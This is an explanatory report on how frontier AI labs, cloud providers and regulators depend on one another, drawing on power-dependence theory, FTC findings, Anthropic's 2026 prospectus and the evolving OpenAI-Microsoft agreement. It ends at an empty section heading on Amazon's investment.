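# How frontier AI labs, cloud providers and regulators depend on and change one another

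## What do AI labs, cloud providers and regulators need from one another?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. This takes very large amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the data-centre capacity to run them. Most labs rent much of their compute from cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle and CoreWeave. Regulators are public bodies that make, apply or enforce rules for labs and cloud providers. Here the term includes competition authorities and, more loosely, government testing centres without binding powers. One of these centres belongs to the US Commerce Department, which founded it as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it CAISI in 2025 and called it CAISSI by November 2026. The three groups have lasting relationships, or ties, through contracts, shareholdings,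 testing agreements and legal duties.

One organisation can play more than one of these roles. Microsoft rents out computing through Azure, trains its own models and holds a large stake in OpenAI. Google runs a cloud business, owns Google DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic, a competitor. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats such overlaps as common. It uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart the ties among AI organisations, with an arrow from the supplier ("upstream") to the recipient ("downstream") wherever a tie has a direction. A company can be upstream in one tie and downstream in another. Where the arrows form a loop, as when a cloud provider invests in a lab that pays it for compute, neither partner is clearly upstream.

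Governments also support, regulate and buy AI, which is why Cen and colleagues include public bodies in their network. In the United States, Congress writes laws, the Commerce Department tests models, other departments buy them, and the Federal Trade Commission can take companies to court. These bodies have different powers and often different aims, so saying that "the government" depends on a lab is rarely precise enough.

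### What passes between them

| Pair | What the first gives the second | What the second gives the first |
|---|---|---|
| Lab and cloud provider | Payments for compute, models to resell, sometimes shares or rights to technology | Compute, capital, access to business customers |
| Lab and regulator | Access to models, technical knowledge | Permission to operate, public contracts, credibility |
| Cloud provider and regulator | Computing for public agencies, knowledge about data centres and their users | Permission to build and to acquire companies, public contracts |

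The terms in the first row vary a good deal. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, compares two of the largest partnerships as they stood in April 2026, shortly before Microsoft and OpenAI amended theirs. Microsoft could use OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, build the models into its own products and resell OpenAI's services through Azure. It also held shares in OpenAI and had a revenue-sharing arrangement with it, and OpenAI had promised to buy a very large amount of cloud services. Anthropic had granted Amazon no comparable rights. Amazon had invested in Anthropic but was mainly a supplier and distributor, providing much of Anthropic's compute and offering its model, Claude, to customers through the Bedrock service.

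BCLP argues that Anthropic was not much the freer of the two, because a lab can become tied to a provider through engineering as well as through contract. Engineers fit a model's design, its training software and the underlying chips to one another, so moving the work to different chips takes effort and may reduce performance. Renegotiating a contract's intellectual property terms would not undo years of that engineering. The argument is plausible, but BCLP does not estimate how much effort or performance a lab would lose by moving, and the strength of the technical tie depends on both.

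Money explains less in the other two rows. Regulators need to understand systems that they did not build and often cannot inspect without the developer's help. Labs need legal freedom to release their products. Cloud providers need planning consent for data centres and, for some acquisitions, clearance from competition authorities. Many public agencies, in turn, run their systems on rented computing.

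### From dependence to power

Comparing such different needs requires a common definition, and the usual one comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he objected to research that ranked people as powerful or weak in general. X may dominate Y and still give way to Z, so power is a property of a relation, and calling someone powerful requires specifying whom they have power over.

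In Emerson's account, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can provide. It falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, once A counts the cost of the alternative. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. The central premise joins the two:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. A cloud provider therefore has power over a lab to the extent that the lab needs its compute and cannot readily rent the same elsewhere. The lab has power over the provider to the extent that the provider wants its payments or models and has no comparable customer. When both depend heavily on each other, each can exert a great deal of control over the other, even if their power is equal. Emerson also treats power as a potential that becomes visible only when one side demands something the other would rather refuse,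 so a partnership without open conflict is poor evidence that neither partner could coerce the other.

A new relationship can also shift power in an existing one. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with, until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two playmates now needs the first one less and, Emerson predicts, will slowly come to dominate, whether or not anyone notices. In the same way, a cloud provider that signs a second large lab gains power over the first, even if their contract doesn't change.

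Emerson considered lopsided relationships unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side then looks for relief. A lab that depends too heavily on one provider could restore balance in four ways: reduce its need for compute, find other suppliers, make itself more valuable to the provider, or join with the provider's other customers to bargain together. BCLP notes that Anthropic spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, which fits the second option. A legal right to inspect a model similarly gives a regulator a way to get information without relying on the lab's goodwill.

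Emerson distinguished these four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side makes the stronger side's demands less painful to meet without changing the imbalance. Tuning software to one provider's chips seems similar, since the lab gets more from each chip it rents but finds it harder to switch providers.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's reasoning to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. They describe managers who want their organisation to survive and keep its freedom of action, but who must get what they need from outsiders with their own aims. AcaWiki's summary of the book, *The external control of organizations*, lists three things that determine how dependent an organisation is: how important the resource is, how concentrated control over it is, and who has discretion over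 its allocation. Importance depends only partly on cost. The book's test of a critical resource, quoted in Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008), is whether the organisation could keep functioning without it, so a resource can be critical even if it accounts for a tiny share of spending. Legal permission, for example, may cost a lab little compared with compute, but without it the lab has no models it can lawfully release and sell.

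Pfeffer and Salancik also listed ways that organisations manage dependence. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) ranks these tactics by how much freedom an organisation gives up. It gives up the least by keeping alternative suppliers and a little more by joining an association. Next come alliances and joint ventures, then giving the partner a seat on the board, and finally merger. Davis and Cobb class minority investments as alliances, which puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI around the middle of the scale. An organisation can also simply comply with a demand, but Nienhüser explains that outsiders then expect their next demand to succeed too. By that reasoning, a lab that agrees to one voluntary government test should expect a request for another.

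### Power imbalance and mutual dependence

Pfeffer and Salancik put two different things under the single heading of interdependence. One is how unequal the partners' needs are, and the other is how much the partners need each other in total. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint, absorption*, blamed ambiguities of this kind for leaving the theory "more of an appealing metaphor" than a basis for testable research, and they separated the two:

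Power imbalance = |D(A on B) − D(B on A)|

Mutual dependence = D(A on B) + D(B on A)

Emerson already had both ideas. He called the difference between two parties' dependence on each other "power advantage", with a plus or minus sign showing who held it. He measured "cohesion" as the average of the two dependences, whereas later researchers use the sum.

An example with invented figures shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that one can score dependence from 0 to 10.

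| Invented situation | Lab's dependence on cloud provider | Cloud provider's dependence on lab | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab has one provider | 9 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| The lab adds a second provider | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The lab keeps one provider, which comes to rely on its payments and models | 9 | 8 | 1 | 17 |

Power is more evenly balanced between the lab and the provider in the second and third situations than in the first. But their overall dependence on each other falls when the lab adds another provider and rises when the provider comes to rely more on the lab.

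The measures also predict different behaviour. Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers and acquisitions between industries among US public companies from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, and power imbalance made them less likely. Davis and Cobb report the explanation that a powerful firm has little reason to give up its advantage by merging with a dependent one, while the weaker firm wants to merge but cannot make it happen. On the invented figures, a full merger would therefore be most likely in the third situation. The finding does not apply in the same way to ties with regulators, because a lab cannot merge with a regulator and companies have to manage that dependence by other means.

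A firm may not benefit from having more power than its partner. Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied how two large US carmakers dealt with their suppliers. Purchasing relationships worked better for the carmaker where mutual dependence was high, partly because the carmaker and supplier did more together and exchanged better information. Where the carmaker had more power than the supplier, its results were worse, which contradicted the researchers' hypothesis. A study of two carmakers is limited evidence about cloud computing, but it is a reason to doubt that a cloud provider always gains by keeping a lab weak.

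*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens) pooled 147 studies and found that dependence leads organisations to form alliances, joint ventures, shared board memberships and mergers, whichever of the two measures researchers use. These arrangements were associated with greater autonomy and legitimacy, meaning that outsiders regard the organisation's conduct as proper. Autonomy was associated with better performance, but legitimacy was not. A lab might therefore have good reason to sign a testing agreement with a government for the sake of legitimacy, even if it earned nothing from it.

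The theory is weaker on which arrangement an organisation will choose, and when. Nienhüser judges it well confirmed overall but concedes that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out the conditions under which organisations comply or resist. Davis and Cobb fault early research for drawing conclusions about single firms from comparisons of whole industries. Pfeffer and Salancik's 1978 book reported that concentrated industries had more directors serving on the boards of competing firms. US law had banned that practice since 1914, and the pattern probably arose because the data grouped soap makers and drug companies into one "chemicals" industry. Likewise, a count of ties between AI labs and cloud providers in general does not show how much any one lab depends on any one provider.

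### When change in one group changes another

Both measures describe a tie at a single moment. The three groups may also shape one another over the years, a process known by the biological term co-evolution. In *Don’t ask “when is it coevolution?” — ask “how?”*, Yoder explains that the strict definition requires two species to adapt specifically to each other and at the same time, but considers this too narrow for the many ways in which species influence each other's evolution.

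Researchers who study organisations and economies adopted a looser version of coevolution. *Coevolution and dynamic processes* traces the idea in economics through followers of Joseph Schumpeter, including Richard Nelson and Johann Peter Murmann. In management research, Lewin and Volberda (1999), in *Prolegomena on Coevolution*, proposed it as a way to move beyond a dispute over whether firms adapt to their surroundings or the surroundings weed out firms that do not fit. If firms also alter their surroundings, both accounts are incomplete. Murmann (2013), in *The Coevolution of Industries and Important Features of Their Environments*, used evidence from five countries over 60 years to argue that this two-way influence helps explain why some groups of firms come to dominate a market.

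Lewin, Long and Carroll (1999) say in *The Coevolution of New Organizational Forms* that research on coevolution has to follow organisations over time, allow for causes in several directions and delayed effects, and account for differences between countries. They also separate institutions such as regulation, which adapt together with firms, from outside forces such as technological change, which can affect everyone at once.

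A claim that two groups, A and B, co-evolve must meet three conditions. A change in A must come before a change in B and cause it, the change in B must then alter A, and no outside cause may account for both. These conditions drop the biologists' requirement that the changes be simultaneous, because influence through contracts and statutes can take years to show.

Many plausible stories meet only the first condition. Drees and Heugens found that after US authorities adopted stricter merger guidelines, companies turned from mergers to less regulated arrangements such as alliances. If nothing else in those years explains the shift, regulators changed firms. It would be co-evolution only if the spread of alliances had then led the authorities to change their rules or methods again.

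The third condition is the hardest to apply to AI because the labs produce much of the technological change that Lewin and colleagues treat as an outside force. Suppose a startling new model appears, and within a year a lab doubles its spending on compute and its home government passes an AI law. If a foreign competitor built the model, the spending and the law have a common outside cause and may not have affected each other. If the lab built the model, its own work helped bring about the law, but we would still need to find out whether the law changed what the lab did next.

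## Why do labs and cloud providers sign such large deals?

A lab that plans to train a larger model in two years has to order the compute well in advance, sometimes before the data centre exists. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The cloud provider has to pay for buildings, power and chips before the lab starts paying rent, so it wants a firm promise of payment. A long contract with a large minimum payment meets both needs.

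Such a contract usually comes with other arrangements. The provider may also buy shares in the lab, sell the lab's models to its own customers, develop chips with the lab's engineers or guarantee the rent on someone else's data centre. The best public evidence on how these arrangements fit together is a study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before it first sold shares to the public.

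### The parts of a deal

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. In January 2024 the agency ordered the five companies to provide contracts, internal documents and written answers. Its technology staff used the material they received by that September and public information up to January 2025. They did not collect evidence from rival clouds or customers, and they stressed that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. They also blacked out or anonymised confidential details, so the report often refers to "at least one" cloud provider without naming it.

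Cloud providers generally received a stake in the lab and a share of some of its revenue, and the lab promised to spend much of the investment on the provider's cloud. Other terms varied. At least one lab effectively could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Some contracts restricted a lab's dealings with other cloud providers. More than one partnership gave the cloud provider access to some of the lab's core technology, sometimes with the right to test it or use it commercially.

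Besides capital and customers, the labs gained technical support, and some received much larger discounts on compute than the cloud providers advertised. The providers gained a long-term customer, popular models to sell, and early knowledge of what a leading lab would need from future data centres and chips. At least one provider wanted to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. Another motive was to catch up. In one internal document, a provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete, and at least one provider planned to train its models on its partner's output.

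The providers also saw limited risk in building for a single lab. One noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the same machines to others or use them itself. Any shares the providers held in the labs could become very valuable. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments in the third quarter of 2025, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026).

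FTC staff wrote that the partnerships might leave less compute and fewer skilled engineers for other developers, make it harder for a lab to change provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. Some evidence supported the first concern. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing and could not commit to long contracts. Staff did not determine whether the partnerships had harmed competition overall.

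### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By October 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, while Google had invested about $23 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). These stakes give the two companies little formal control. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor a board observer, according to Mint's *Explained*.

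The supply contracts bind Anthropic more tightly. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon also releases its promised financing in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the terms of the largest deals in the October filing:

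| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Lasts until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google's TPU chips | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | AWS computing, including Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips on Azure | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
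| Broadcom | TPUs on five-year leases | About $161.2 billion | Varies by lease | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Only in limited cases |

Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training and cloud provider, but the minimum it must pay Google is larger and due sooner. The minimum payments average nearly $16 billion a year to Google and $11 billion a year to Amazon. In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic raised its minimum commitment to Google to about $121 billion.

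Published totals for all these promises differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they include different things and were calculated at different dates. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) summarises a count by Fortune. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) covers the November amendment, in which Anthropic filled in a table of obligations that it had left blank in October.

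| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, in CNA | Deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD as they stood in the draft; Anthropic must pay about 80% regardless of use |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, in UA.News | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All the deals named in the October filing, adding minimums, maximums and estimates together |
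| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, in National Law Review | Purchase commitments of about $314 billion, with leases making up nearly all the rest |

The November figure is the most complete, but it leaves out $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed sum. The $200 billion Google deal reported in May, and covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, is also larger than the minimum in the filing. Part of the difference may be extra TPU capacity that Anthropic has reserved but not yet committed to buy at a fixed price.

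### Following a customer's dollar

When a company bought Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud marketplace in 2025, the cloud provider billed it, collected the payment, kept about 16 cents of each dollar and passed the other 84 to Anthropic. The estimate comes from Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) and is based on marketplace sales of $2.16 billion and distribution fees of $351 million.

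Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and earned $4.6 billion in revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the newsletter thezvi. That is about $1.59 spent on compute for each dollar of revenue. The 84 cents from the marketplace sale covered little more than half of that, and Anthropic also had salaries to pay. Investors had to cover the gap, and some of them were the cloud companies supplying the compute.

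Anthropic's compute spending fell quickly relative to its revenue, to about 55 cents per dollar in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of that compute served paying customers, while most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Much of the money customers pay therefore funds future models, which the lab hopes to sell through the same marketplaces.

Sales through cloud providers made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure includes Microsoft, while the earlier ones cover only Amazon and Google. The share had more or less levelled off by 2026, though revenue from these sales was still growing fast.

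The cost of selling through partners may still be rising. Anthropic's fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, Hindustan Times reports. That increase alone equals about 35 cents for each dollar sold through cloud providers, more than twice the 2025 rate. But channel partners include companies besides the three cloud providers, so the fees paid to those three may have risen much less.

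How Anthropic records these sales also affects the figures. It counts the full dollar a customer pays as revenue and the cloud's 16-cent fee as a marketing cost, because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI has told investors that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says it follows established accounting practice. Subtracting the fees from 2025 revenue would lower the clouds' share from 47% to about 43%, so Anthropic would still depend on the clouds under either method.

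In return for that cut, Anthropic gets access to large sales forces and to companies that already have cloud accounts, but it gives up some control over its cash. Reuters found that outside companies were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with a cloud provider could therefore delay payments for work Anthropic had already done.

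### Google's lease guarantees

A young company that wants its own data centres faces a further obstacle, because lenders may doubt that it can pay rent for many years. Anthropic's bonds have a credit rating one notch below investment grade. Google has helped by lending its reputation as well as its money, in an arrangement that The Straits Times' *Google's backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* describes in detail. (The title is in Singapore dollars; the deal is worth US$35 billion.)

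The arrangement covers five data centres in the United States and has two layers of debt. The first pays for the buildings. Several developers, including the former cryptocurrency miner TeraWulf, raised more than $15 billion for them by selling bonds. Fluidstack, a cloud company working with Anthropic, agreed to lease space at all five sites. Google promised to repay the bondholders if Fluidstack defaults or goes bankrupt, but only once a data centre is running and Fluidstack's lease has begun.

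The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are financing a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic will lease TPUs, chips that Google developed with the chip designer Broadcom. Broadcom used its high credit rating to help secure the money.

Anthropic gets computing capacity that it could hardly have financed alone on such terms. Google sells more chips and gains a customer for data centres that it doesn't have to build. But if demand for AI fell sharply, Google could lose chip sales just as it had to pay Fluidstack's debts. Anthropic also faces a risk. According to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), it warned in its prospectus that capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers lose their financing.

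### What makes leaving costly

A lab that moved its work to another provider would still owe the old one the rest of the minimum it had agreed to spend, so it might pay for the same computing twice. It would also have to adapt its software and move its data, which cloud companies may charge for.

Software can make it slow for a lab to change chips or cloud providers. Programs that interact directly with an AI chip often work only with that type of chip. For example, Nvidia's CUDA software runs only on Nvidia chips, and Amazon's Neuron software runs only on Amazon's. A lab that changed chips would have to rewrite and retune its chip-specific code. Even a move between clouds can take a long time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft Azure, and FTC staff found signs in its public code that the move was still under way 17 months later.

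When the FTC published its report, a lab could use Amazon's or Google's AI chips only through that company's cloud, so changing clouds meant changing chips. That link has since weakened. Google's chips are going into data centres that Fluidstack leases. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Amazon's October earnings call, reports that Amazon plans to offer its Trainium chips outside AWS by the end of 2027. A lab may soon be able to leave Amazon's cloud and keep using Amazon's chips, though it would still depend on Amazon to make them.

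Anthropic already runs its work on chips from several makers, using software it wrote for the purpose. It is also pursuing a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners provide buildings, power and day-to-day operation while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. UA.News reports that one five-year lease under the plan will cost $125.2 billion before interest. The plan would make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it, but would add another very large fixed obligation.

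Despite these efforts, Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient. The non-cancellable contracts and OpenAI's slow move to Azure support this warning. The warning alone would not show how likely the harm is, because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply it, sell its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned that they can see its prices and commercial terms, might favour their own models, and might consider what they learn when deciding how much compute to give it. The concern about information is more credible because FTC staff found that at least one cloud provider saw weekly data on its partner's revenue.

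The same problem is more serious with SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, a direct competitor to Claude. Its contract with Anthropic will be worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice. This frees Anthropic from a long commitment, but it also lets a rival withdraw a large supply of compute within three months.

### Who depends more on whom?

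Cloud companies' order backlogs show how much they depend on the labs. A backlog is revenue that customers have promised by contract but that the company has not yet earned. The investment bank Jefferies put the combined backlog of the major cloud companies at $2.34 trillion in mid-2026, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. Its estimates of how much of the backlog, and of current revenue, came from OpenAI and Anthropic appear in Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026):

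| Cloud provider | The two labs' share of the backlog | The two labs' share of cloud revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 45–50% | 6% |
| Google | 40% | 45% |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 25% |

Google already relies heavily on the labs' payments. Amazon got a minority of its cloud revenue from the two labs that quarter, and Jefferies expected their share to reach 12–18% in the following quarter. But nearly half of Amazon's contracted future revenue depends on them.

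Microsoft's dependence may have been falling. In January 2026, OpenAI alone accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion commercial backlog, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the other 55% came from a broad range of customers and had grown by 28%. The decline is uncertain because the January and mid-year figures may use different methods.

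Dependence, as Emerson defines it, also reflects how easily each side could replace the other. Cloud providers could do so more easily in late 2026 because compute was scarce. They could probably find other tenants if they lost a lab, but a lab that lost a large provider could not quickly replace that capacity. Anthropic described itself as consistently short of compute. In the third quarter, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. That purchase contributed to an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one.

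Google's advantage was smaller than Amazon's because Google needed the labs' current payments more and had guaranteed debts on data centres that Anthropic was due to use. Anthropic also had some protection because all three large clouds sold Claude. If one made Claude harder to buy, customers could get it from the other two.

Anthropic also became less dependent on the cloud companies for capital. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for the company itself, and it raised another $26 billion in a private placement. But it still relied partly on a supplier, since Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of the privately placed shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

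The cloud providers' stronger position depends on the shortage of compute as well as on their contracts, so a fall in demand would weaken it. They plan to rent a failed lab's machines to someone else, but that would be much harder if the whole industry needed less compute. They also cannot collect money that a lab does not have. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against obligations of $895 billion. In a deep slump, the providers might have to accept lower payments to keep their largest customer in business.

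### Is the money going round in circles?

Critics call these deals circular because a cloud company invests in a lab, which then spends the money on that company's computing. This raises the cloud company's sales, which may persuade its shareholders to fund more data centres. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, much of it on Nvidia systems. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reports that, in the same deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

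In internal documents that FTC staff read, several companies appeared to treat the investment in a lab and the lab's cloud spending as linked. One provider listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Cloud companies have argued that the two are separate, and one told reporters that different teams had negotiated the investment and the cloud contract.

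Jing, who worked on the study while at the FTC, also worries that tying investment to cloud spending hurts competition by shutting out smaller providers, which may offer equally good service but cannot afford to invest billions in their customers. The evidence since then is mixed. Nscale and Lambda have each won contracts with Anthropic worth more than $40 billion, so small providers can get business from a leading lab. But their larger rivals can raise money far more cheaply. CoreWeave, one of the biggest specialist providers, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, four times its operating income, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

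The cloud companies' main defence is that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Acting on that belief, Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending for the year. Over the previous 12 months, it had spent $42.4 billion more cash than its operations brought in.

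Prices are stronger evidence of demand than an executive's description of it. CoreWeave reported that rents for older generations of Nvidia chips had risen by 30–50% in a single quarter. Such rents normally fall as newer chips arrive. CoreWeave raised its own prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). However, the labs' own purchases may have caused some of the increase, since Anthropic made its large short-term purchases in the same quarter.

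High demand also does not guarantee that the data centres will pay for themselves. The investor Jim Chanos, who bets on share prices falling, calculated that CoreWeave was earning a pre-tax return of only 2–3% on its invested capital.

Comparing the size of the investments with the size of the contracts is a better test of circularity. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, so Amazon's investment could have covered the whole contract. By late 2026 Amazon had invested or promised about $33 billion, while Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google had invested or promised about $43 billion, and Anthropic's commitment to Google was roughly $121 billion. Even if Anthropic spent each company's entire investment on that company's contract, the money would cover less than a third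 of the commitment to Amazon and little more than a third of the commitment to Google. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

By 2026, customers were paying for much of Anthropic's compute. Figures in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) imply that the company spent about $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of the year, or 57 cents for each dollar of revenue. The criticism that these deals are circular, with suppliers funding the labs' purchases from them, fits 2025, when Anthropic spent more on compute than it earned, much better than 2026.

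It could fit again later, because most of the payments are still to come. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's obligations at more than $70 billion over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, with a similar amount due by 2045. After the first year, Anthropic would owe roughly $115 billion a year until the end of 2030. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, so sales will have to keep growing fast for customers, rather than investors, to pay those bills.

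## Does competition loosen the ties between labs and cloud providers?

In 2019, OpenAI agreed to get all its cloud computing from Microsoft. In October 2026, Google became the third large cloud company, after Microsoft and Amazon, to offer OpenAI's models. Between those dates, OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement at least four times and announced the main terms each time, so outsiders can trace how their relationship changed.

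A tie can loosen without ending. A lab may add a second supplier while the first keeps all its rights. The first supplier may also give up exclusivity, meaning contract terms that bar one or both partners from making the same arrangement with others. A supplier that loses exclusivity may still sell the lab more than before, as Microsoft did. The tie ends only when the contracts lapse and neither company owns a share of the other.

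### OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

The agreement mainly covers what only Microsoft may supply or sell, what Microsoft may do with OpenAI's technology, how the companies share revenue, and what happens if OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work. In the table below, an API is the interface that other companies' software uses to access a model.

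| Date | Exclusive to Microsoft | Microsoft's rights to the technology | Revenue share | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | All cloud computing | Preferred partner for selling whatever OpenAI chooses to license | None announced | Licences cover only technology short of AGI |
| January 2023 | All computing for research, products and the API | Can sell the models and build them into its own products | Microsoft reportedly gets 20% of OpenAI's revenue | As before, reportedly with a profit test |
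| January 2025 | The API, plus first refusal on new computing capacity | Use in its own products until 2030 | Payments in both directions until 2030 | No change announced |
| October 2025 | The API and the licence, until AGI | Models and products until 2032, even after AGI | Continues until AGI | A panel of experts must confirm it |
| February 2026 | No change | No change | No change; covers OpenAI's sales through other clouds | No change |
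| Since April 2026 | Nothing, but products reach Azure first | Non-exclusive licence until 2032 | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing | None |

Most of these terms come from the companies' own announcements. The 20% figure comes from Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*.

OpenAI (2019) said it made its first deal with Microsoft because it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and building a product to earn the money would have changed its focus. It decided to license some of its technology instead, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the lab had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

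By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Data Center Dynamics reports that most of the investment was in cloud credits, which OpenAI had to spend on Microsoft's computers. In the new agreement, OpenAI (2023) promised to run all its work on Azure. But Microsoft (2023) added that each company could sell the resulting technology independently. The partners therefore also became competitors, since a business could now buy access to the same model from either company.

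In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order and could go elsewhere if Microsoft turned it down. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and other companies. A few months later, OpenAI added Google as a supplier. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft had long delayed that deal, according to Techzine's *OpenAI also adds Google as a cloud partner*.

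OpenAI then needed Microsoft's support to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published that October, Microsoft backed the change and held a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future computing orders in exchange for OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also became free to develop AGI alone or with other partners. Less than a week later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing deal with Amazon (Fortune, 2025).

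### Amazon's investment and the end of exclusivity

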